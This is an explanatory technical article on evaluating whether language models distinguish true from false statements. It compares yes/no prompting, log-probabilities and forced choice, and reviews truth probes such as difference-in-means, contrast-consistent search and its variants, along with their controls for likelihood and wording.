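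Using equal numbers of true and false statements stops this bias from inflating the overall accuracy, which is 62.5%. If 80% of the statements were true, the same model would score 85%. Balancing the statements doesn't change the model's answers, so the model still accepts three quarters of the false ones.

Reversing the question lets us remove the bias from the score. Half the difference between the direct and reversed margins is

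[(e + 1.5) − (1.5 − e)] / 2 = e

Judging each statement by whether e is above zero gives the right answer for three out of four true statements and three out of four false ones. This works only if the bias is equally strong in both wordings.

A calibrated threshold replaces zero with a cut-off chosen on other labeled statements. A cut-off of 1.5 gives the same result as reversing the question, classifying three quarters of the true statements and three quarters of the false ones correctly. This method needs only one wording of the question, but the bias must be similar in the calibration and test statements. Neither method changes the ranking of the statements, so the AUC stays at 0.81.

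Comparing the two margins within each pair works better because it cancels the bias. The true statement has the higher margin in all four pairs.

### Yes, no and reversed questions in real models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarizes such biases with a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. Only 9 of 29 models exceeded 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 had an overall accuracy of 75.6% and a floor of 57.0%, while Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% and a floor of 9.5%. Where possible, the models answered without written reasoning, so these figures may not apply to models that reason first.

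Reversing a question can also make it harder. Across all models, accuracy was 71.0% for "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for "Is it false that…?" The form of the negation mattered even more. Opus 4.7 was right 78.1% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 20.8% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". People often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, and the model may have taken it that way, since its share of yes answers rose from 10% to 66%. A reversed question should therefore use a word such as "false" or "wrong".

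People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias on questions about legal texts. Some prompts offered a neutral choice between two options, while others asked "Do you agree that…?" or "Do you disagree that…?" Braun concludes that in English the models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

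The published counts don't clearly support this. A consistent model answers yes to only one of the "agree" and "disagree" versions, so it should answer yes half the time. GPT-4o answered yes 49% of the time, while the other four models leaned towards yes, at between 60% and 65%. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in the neutral wording. But answering "no" to the "disagree" version supports the first option, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

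### Log-probabilities against direct questions

Kauf and colleagues compared log-probabilities with direct questions in three models of 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The models had to distinguish plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is close to judging truth but not the same. In the hardest set, the two sentences swap roles, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Mistral's results on this set were:

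| Method | Guessing | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, both sentences judged correctly | 25% | 14% | 46% |

The best question gave higher accuracy than log-probabilities for the instruction-trained version of Mistral, but Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing when asked the same question. Log-probabilities worked for all three models, with accuracies of 71% to 82% on the hardest set and 91% to 97% on two easier ones. Instruction training usually changed these accuracies little, though it significantly lowered Mistral's on the hardest set.

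Larger and newer models can be more accurate when asked directly than when judged by log-probability. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on where a sentence should place emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Log-probability was more accurate than guessing in every model, and more accurate than direct questions in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice was far more accurate than log-probability, reaching 95.3% in the largest.

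Pasternak showed each pair in both orders and counted it as correct if

log P(A | right sentence is A) + log P(B | right sentence is B) > log P(B | right sentence is A) + log P(A | right sentence is B)

As with crossed pairs, a preference for the letter A or for the first position cancels out. The yes-or-no score canceled label bias in a similar way, but it was generally the least accurate method in larger models, so something besides label bias must lower its accuracy.

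Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely add emphasis unless asked, which makes the log-probabilities of both sentences less informative. When random symbols such as "$:#" replaced capitals and bold type, log-probabilities lost more accuracy than forced choice did. Forced choice then did significantly better than log-probabilities in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. Pasternak suggests testing whether the same happens with obviously false statements, which models may also be unlikely to write. If it does, comparing likelihoods could underestimate how well a large model distinguishes true statements from false ones.

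*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found higher accuracy with questions than with log-probabilities, in a study of what people infer from words such as "some". However, it defines accuracy as the share of TRUE responses over the whole set, so a bias towards TRUE would also raise the score. Asking a model about its own probabilities doesn't replace measuring them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models, among other questions, which sentence they were more likely to produce, and found no evidence that their answers drew on privileged knowledge of their own probabilities.

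### What showing both statements adds

Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026), in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, gave GPT-5.2 a set of 235 true claims from articles on syntax and a false counterpart for each. One true claim is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an "absolutive" subject, and the false version has "ergative" instead.

| Presentation | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Overall |
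|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time | 52.0% | 92.3% | 72.1% |
| Lists of ten | 68.5% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| Pairs, true claim first | – | – | 80.9% |
| Pairs, false claim first | – | – | 78.3% |

When shown claims one at a time, the model rejected 48% of the true ones. Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute this more to caution than to ignorance. Another possible reason is that some claims hold only within a particular theory of grammar.

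They describe the higher scores for pairs as inflated, because choosing the better of two claims is easier than judging one. If the model had used only its separate verdicts, and guessed whenever it accepted or rejected both claims, it would have chosen correctly about 72% of the time. It scored 6 to 9 points higher than that, so it could often rank two claims even when it would have given them the same verdict. The pair scores are useful for measuring a preference between statements, but they overstate how often the model would recognize a true claim shown alone.

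The order of the claims had no consistent effect. The model did slightly better when the true claim came first, but when both claims were true it chose the second 61% of the time. A single correction for position would therefore not work, and each pair has to appear in both orders.

### Choosing prompts and reporting the spread

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on science questions from ARC-Challenge by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. This change in scoring also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models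 under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Likelihood scoring was the unstable method, which is a warning for anyone comparing likelihoods. Written answers weren't completely stable either. When people checked samples from six collections, 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. Average accuracy can stay the same while answers to particular questions change.

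A single wording can still have a large effect on a newer model's accuracy. In the benchmark of probability words, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 50% to 88% across five forms of question. Without the form that includes "Does it not follow that…?", the range was 74% to 88%.

A test can limit these effects as follows:

1. Write several prompts before seeing any results, covering more than one of the four methods. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how noise in an evaluation affects which prompts rank highest. A prompt that wins on a small sample may owe its place to chance.
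2. For questions about single statements, use equal numbers of true and false ones, add an unambiguous reversed question, and report accuracy separately for true and false statements. Set any threshold on other statements.
3. For forced choices, show every pair in both orders and report how often the model chooses the same statement. If the model's answers are random samples, repeat the same order as well. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) uses this control to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between samples.
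4. Include pairs in which both statements are true, to reveal preferences for a position or a style.
5. Report the result for each prompt, the mean and the spread. When calculating a margin of error, keep all versions of a pair together.

Suppose five prompts give win rates of 81%, 80%, 78%, 74% and 62%. The mean is 75%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Leaving out the last prompt would raise the mean to 78% and reduce the standard deviation to 3.1 points. Researchers should therefore exclude a prompt only under a rule they set beforehand, such as a minimum share of readable answers.

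## Finding a truth direction and separating it from text probability

A probe reads a model's activations instead of its answers, so its score doesn't depend on how likely the model is to output "TRUE" or the letter A. But a probe can use any property that differs between the true and false statements in its training data. True statements are often more probable text, so a probe that detects text probability can score as well as one that detects truth.

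### Choosing where to read the activations

Researchers first choose the token and layer whose activations the probe will take as input. They then fit the probe to statements on one topic and test it on others, because a probe that works only on statements about cities may have learned something about cities instead of truth.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studied Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, chose the token and layer by patching, or copying activations from one run of the model into another. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The researchers saved the activations from a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then ran the Chicago version, replaced its activations at a single token and layer with the saved ones, and measured how much log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) changed.

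Replacing activations had a large effect in three places. At the name of the city, it probably just changed Chicago to Toronto. At the end of the prompt, it replaced the answer the model was about to give. The third place was the last word of the statement and the full stop, where the activations seem to summarize the whole statement. The researchers therefore used the activations at the full stop, from the latest layer where replacing them still had a large effect (layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model). In the largest model, the full stop had this role for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

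This way of choosing the layer doesn't depend on any probe's accuracy. Many studies instead try every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result unless they choose the layer using separate statements. The choice of token also matters. When the researchers read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

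### The difference-in-means probe

The simplest probe uses the average activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻. The truth direction is the difference between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To classify a new statement, we subtract the overall mean from its activations to get x, and calculate

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here θᵀx multiplies each number in θ by the matching number in x and adds the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The statement counts as true if p(x) is above 0.5.

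Suppose activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands. The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so θ is (2, 0) and the overall mean is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3) after we subtract the mean. Then θᵀx = 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1 and p(x) = 0.73, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

Now suppose that b reflects how famous the city is, and that a rises by 0.5 whenever b rises by 1, whether or not the statement is true. The new statement's b is 3 above the mean, so we would expect its a to be 1.5 above the mean because of the city's fame. It is only 0.5 above, so the statement is probably false. A second version of the probe makes this correction:

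p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activation values vary together within the true statements and within the false ones. The researchers used the corrected version only when the test and training statements came from the same dataset, because fame might affect the activations differently on another topic.

Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, chooses the weights that best separate true from false training statements. This can help with classification, but the resulting direction may not be the one the model uses to represent truth.

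### A control for likely text

In the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*, truth correlated positively with log-probability for plain statements (0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations) but negatively for their negations (−0.63 and −0.89).

A probe that detects only likelihood should therefore do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones. To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 10,000 texts unrelated to factual truth. An earlier Llama model generated each text, which ended with either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart is a likelihood probe.

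The likelihood probes were accurate on some datasets, such as the plain Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements worked across more of the datasets, so their accuracy can't be due to this kind of likelihood alone. However, the control only covers how expected the last token is in arbitrary text, and a model may represent the plausibility of a factual claim differently.

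A probe may be detecting close association, such as that between Beijing and China, rather than truth. A plain statement that links two associated names tends to be true, while a negated one, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", tends to be false. Training on both forms makes the association useless to the probe, as crossed pairs do, because each city-country pair appears once in a true statement and once in a false one.

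Adding the negated city statements to the training set improved probe accuracy on other datasets, mainly on the negated Spanish translations. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also helped, even though the test statements did not resemble number comparisons. For the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

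Plots of the activations suggest how a model might separate association from truth. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones, as we would expect if these layers mainly represented how closely the city and country are associated. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. The researchers suggest that the model first represents this association, then computes whether the whole statement is true.

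### The likelihood direction also changes the model's answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether a direction affects the model's answers, the researchers added it to the activations while the model judged a false Spanish translation, and subtracted it while the model judged a true one. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement in the training data to the average true one.

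They measured the effect by averaging P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over statements. Suppose this average is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.32. The direction has then closed (0.32 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.70 of the gap. A fraction of 1 means that, with the direction added, the model assigns false statements the same average difference as it normally assigns true ones.

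| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

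The likelihood direction closed about 70% of the gap for false statements in both models, although it came from text with no true or false claims. This casts doubt on treating a change in the model's answers as proof that a direction represents truth. The researchers point out that truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the statements in this test, so pushing the model towards "likely" usually also pushed it towards "true". They could not fully explain why the direction worked so well when the same probe was a poor classifier.

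Repeating the test on negated translations would be more informative, because pushing the model towards likely text should then make its answers worse. The size of the push may also matter, since each direction was scaled using its own training data and the likelihood direction may have been shorter than the truth directions.

### How much the wording predicts

*How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compared probes on the same datasets with a wording-only floor, the accuracy of a classifier that can't see the activations. The classifier used each statement's words, pairs of adjacent words and short letter sequences. It was trained on the same statements as the probe, so any accuracy the probe achieves above the floor must come from the model.

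Within a single dataset, this floor was usually near 50%. It was 46% for cities, where the original researchers had balanced the countries across true and false statements. But it was 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", because the words name the numbers and a classifier can learn the numbers' order from examples. High probe accuracy within either dataset is therefore weak evidence about the model.

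Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because wording learned from one dataset usually doesn't help on another. The table compares the floor with the published accuracy of the difference-in-means probes.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
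| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The paper also expresses a probe's accuracy as a share of the room above the floor:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the Spanish translations, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, so the probe closed 94% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

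The floor of 0.00, like an AUC far below 0.5, means that the clues from the training data predict the wrong label. A "larger than" statement is likely to be true if the number after the phrase is small, so the classifier can learn to associate "than fifty" with truth. That association fails on "smaller than" statements such as "ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two", which is false.

The score of 0.35 has a similar cause. The negated statements repeat the cities and countries with "not" inserted, so a classifier that has memorized the pair "Lomé" and "Togo" as true will also label "The city of Lomé is not in Togo" as true. A simpler classifier, which did not memorize the pairs, scored 0.47.

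Probes can fail in the same way. On "smaller than" statements, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.07, so it had mostly learned which number came first. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.37 on negated cities after training on plain ones, probably because it relied on the association between city and country. The formula for the share above the floor isn't meaningful when the floor is far below chance, so the paper compares these scores directly.

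Even if the classifier scores near chance, a probe that beats it may be detecting something other than truth. The classifier was trained only on the training statements, so it has no information that "Togo" is a likely word after "Lomé". The probe could be detecting likelihood, association or common belief, all of which the language model learned from its training text. The classifier may also have missed some clues in the wording.

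The floor and the likelihood control therefore work best together. A likelihood probe would also do well on plain Spanish translations, so we can't tell from a score of 0.97 against a floor of 0.49 whether the probe tracks truth or likelihood. On negated translations, likely statements are mostly false, so the scores of 0.96 and 0.99 are much stronger evidence, because neither wording nor likelihood can easily explain them. These scores could still reflect common opinion rather than truth.

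### Contrast-consistent search

Difference-in-means probes need labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a truth direction without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

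For each question, such as "Is Lomé in Togo?", we make one text that ends with "Yes" and another that ends with "No", and record the activations of both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, we subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, from each "No" text:

x⁺ = activations of the "Yes" text − μ⁺

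x⁻ = activations of the "No" text − μ⁻

Subtracting each group's average works if the right answer is "yes" about half the time. Each group then contains about as many true statements as false ones, so the subtraction removes only the effect of the last word. If "yes" were almost always right, it would also remove most of the truth signal.

CCS then looks for weights θ and a constant b such that p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b) behaves like a probability of being true. It minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all questions:

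consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that gives every text 0.5 has no consistency penalty, but its confidence penalty is 0.25. The estimated probability that the answer is yes is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the first example.

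These formulas don't determine which end of the direction is "true". A reversed probe, which gives 0.1 and 0.8, also has a low total penalty, 0.02. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. Scored this way, random guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52% rather than 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly with an adjusted cut-off between the two answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. CCS accuracy also varied less with the prompt than the accuracy of direct questioning did. The models were all from 2022 or earlier, and many of the tasks were not about facts. For example, in the movie-review datasets, the "true" text was the one that named the right sentiment.

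In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format alone may have caused the drop. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that the probe found knowledge missing from the model's answers.

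### Why CCS can find something other than truth

Many properties besides truth can minimize the two penalties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible penalty with any division of questions into two groups. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always certain, so both penalties are zero.

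The proof shows that such a probe is possible, but whether CCS finds it depends on which features stand out in the activations. The researchers therefore added a distracting word to movie-review prompts. Half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and half with "Shed", placed after the words "the sentiment of this example is positive" or "negative". In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS had been fairly accurate on the original reviews but scored 50% on the altered ones. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values, it distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

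As a more realistic distraction, each review came with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have detected only whether the word stating her opinion matched the final word, rather than the opinion itself. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

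They also question whether the consistency penalty has much effect. CCS's predictions often matched those of a method that ignores consistency and uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. In the original study, that method averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS.

Adding more logical rules might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but it may not exclude other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups or cultures believe helps a model predict web text, and a coherent set of beliefs also follows the rules of logic. If a model contained only a few such sets, researchers could find them all and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Labels help exclude an unrelated belief, but a person who shares a misconception will label it as true.

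### Normalizing within clusters

"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it is not obvious why it should affect the difference between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that a model also represents combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Here is a made-up example with a single number from the activations:

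| Text ends with | Original | Minus the average for "positive" or "negative" | Minus the average for that answer and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The "positive" texts average 2 and the "negative" texts average −2. After we subtract these averages, the two texts in each pair have opposite signs, as CCS requires, but which one is positive depends only on the added word.

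The remedy is to subtract a separate average for each word. In practice nobody knows the distraction in advance, so the method groups similar pairs automatically. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the truth signal because one text is true and the other false. A clustering algorithm then sorts these averages into groups, such as "Banana" pairs and "Shed" pairs. Within each group, the method takes the activations for each answer separately, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The truth signal remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

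With distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral 7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression with labels. With Alice's opinion, CCS accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. The method based on the top principal component improved from 51% to 81% with the distracting words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues generally found that distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They also could not reproduce one of the earlier experiments, in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies and almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers.

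Clustering did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of general claims, accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor, and clustering changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. Clustering can remove a distraction that differs between groups of questions, but it can't remove the professor's effect because the professor appears in every prompt.

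### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed CCS's two penalties one at a time to see what each does. On five datasets where CCS scored 87% to 100%, it scored 60% to 70% with the consistency penalty alone and 81% to 100% with the confidence penalty alone.

The consistency penalty is not enough by itself because a probe can easily satisfy it by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The probe then gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence penalty pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which often include truth but can also include other prominent features.

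Schouten and Bloem replace both penalties with a single score for each direction v of length 1:

score(v) = −2 × Σ (vᵀx⁺)(vᵀx⁻)

The sum runs over all pairs. If the two texts of a pair lie at 3 and −3 along the direction, they add 18 to the score. If both lie at 3, they subtract 18. If they lie at 0.1 and −0.1, they add only 0.02, so directions along which the texts vary little no longer score well.

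Finding the direction with the highest score is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. If the rows of the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ hold the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, the candidate directions are the eigenvectors of

−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)

and the score of each direction is its eigenvalue. The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same result every time. On Llama 2 7B, it was about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was stable. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs, and the eigenproblem gave 82%.

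The eigenvalues also help to check the data. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs differ mainly in one feature. If several are large, the pairs differ in several, and CCS may find a different one in each run.

COPA, the dataset of plausible causes and effects, had two large eigenvalues. The top direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. The researchers looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as "I smiled at him" from "I confronted him". The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Even a single large eigenvalue would not have shown which feature the pairs isolated, so someone still has to look at the examples or use labels to identify it.

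The method can also separate truth from association. For each city, the researchers used four statements, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the city and country matched, regardless of "not", and the third separated statements with "not" from those without it. The method always produces directions at right angles, so finding them at right angles is not evidence of how the model arranges them.

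### Why training might produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models learn to represent truth because false claims tend to occur together, so recognizing one helps a model predict the next.

To see whether this is enough, they trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "Lomé Togo Lyon France". Every subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes in a text are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. Because "Lomé Togo" is correct, the model can predict that "Lyon" will probably be followed by "France".

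Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first attribute must always allow for both kinds of text. It gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 50% and each wrong one about 0.1%. A model that uses the first attribute can do better:

| Text | Correct second attribute | Each wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First attribute ignored | 50.1% | 0.1% |
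| First attribute correct | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| First attribute wrong | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Tracking truth about doubles the probability of the attribute that actually comes next, whether the text is true or false. That saves about 1 bit of prediction loss per text. With a very large number of attributes, the general saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

If 99% of the texts are true, the saving is only 0.08 bits. The models still learned to separate true texts from false ones, but more slowly. They memorized the facts within 1,000 training steps, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the models stopped confidently predicting the correct second attribute in false texts. The direction still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

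The researchers also worked out how a simplified one-layer model does this. When the model reads "Lomé", it retrieves the attribute it has memorized, "Togo". When it reads the attribute given in the text, it adds a signal with the opposite sign. If that attribute is also "Togo", the two signals largely cancel and the activations become smaller, but if it is "France", they don't cancel. The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length. When the text is true, this magnifies whatever else the activations contain, which makes the prediction for the next attribute more confident.

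The same two stages appeared when the researchers trained small transformers on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false. In Llama 3 8B, which had normal training, the correct last word of a true sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-in-means direction to the activations generally raised the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

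These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that large models learn truth in this way. The drop after false sentences could also come from the model copying their style or wording. In the artificial language, "true" means the attribute that usually follows a subject. If most texts had placed Lomé in France, the model would have treated "France" as correct.

The artificial language also can't separate truth from likelihood, because every false attribute is rare after its subject. A direction that detected surprising tokens would work just as well as one that detected falsehood. Adding negated statements, in which the likely word is often the false one, would test whether the same training pressure can produce a direction for truth.

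## Whether probes still separate true from false when the wording changes

A probe that detects truth should classify "The city of Lomé is in Togo" and "Togo is the country where Lomé lies" the same way. We can test whether the direction it learned from the original statements still works by applying the same weights to the reworded ones. We can also train a new probe on some of the reworded statements and test it on the rest, which shows whether the activations still contain anything that separates true from false.

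Probes can become much worse at separating true from false when the wording changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUC was only 0.57, barely better than guessing, on similar statements that listed five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true.

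A retrained probe can also miss information. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU exam questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. These probes generally did better than ones trained on MMLU, perhaps because the simple statements were cleaner training data. A retrained probe's AUC is therefore only a lower bound on how well the activations separate true from false.

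| Moved probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The same direction separates both wordings |
| Fails | Works | The information is there, but the original probe relied on something else as well |
| Works | Fails | The new training data are too few or too noisy |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, is hard for this probe to read, or was never in the altered text |

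A retrained probe might also seem to work because it learned the task itself. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones. Probes trained on the randomized model's activations for statements about animals had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model with its original weights.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used retraining to find out how much the separation depends on familiar wording. They studied ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Their four main datasets were True-False, TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU. They altered the statements in five ways:

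- typos, with 1 to 5 random character changes per statement
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5
- negation, which also reverses the true and false labels
- the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each altered version of a dataset, they computed the average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the wording was, retrained the probes and measured their AUC. They then fitted a straight line to AUC against perplexity. If familiarity didn't affect AUC, the line would be flat.

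They compared a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) and P(True), which uses only the model's output. For P(True), the prompt gives six worked examples and a statement, then asks whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is

P(True) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with these slopes:

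| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

(The paper's main text swaps the first two True-False figures.) The paper calls the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't exceed 1 in size, so these slopes are useful mainly for comparison. The MMLU slope is about four times the True-False slope with either probe, and three times with P(True).

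Perplexity is an indirect measure of how much similar text a model has seen. OLMo's training data are public, so Haller and colleagues could also count how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurred there. Across versions of the True-False dataset, these counts correlated with perplexity at −0.69, and AUC was higher where the counts were higher. This supports using perplexity to measure unfamiliarity, but it doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the fall in AUC, because a typo breaks up familiar sequences and may also lower AUC in other ways.

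The fall could also have come from facts the model never learned. The researchers checked this by keeping only the MMLU questions Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast. The slope was −0.67 for both the non-linear probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 on all questions in the same analysis. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain the fall. But the model had answered the original questions, so we don't know whether it could still answer the altered ones.

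### Unfamiliar wording or damaged statements

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to the phrasing of their training text. But a typo can remove information from a statement as well as make its wording less familiar. Changing one letter turns the true "Tehran is in Iran" into the false "Tehran is in Iraq", while the label remains "true". Changing a digit can likewise make a true statement about an atomic number in the True-False dataset false. Five changes to "The city of Lomé is in Togo" could alter almost a fifth of its characters. Even a perfect judge would make more mistakes on statements altered in these ways. The study would be more convincing if people had also judged the altered statements, or if the typos had avoided the words that determine whether a statement is true.

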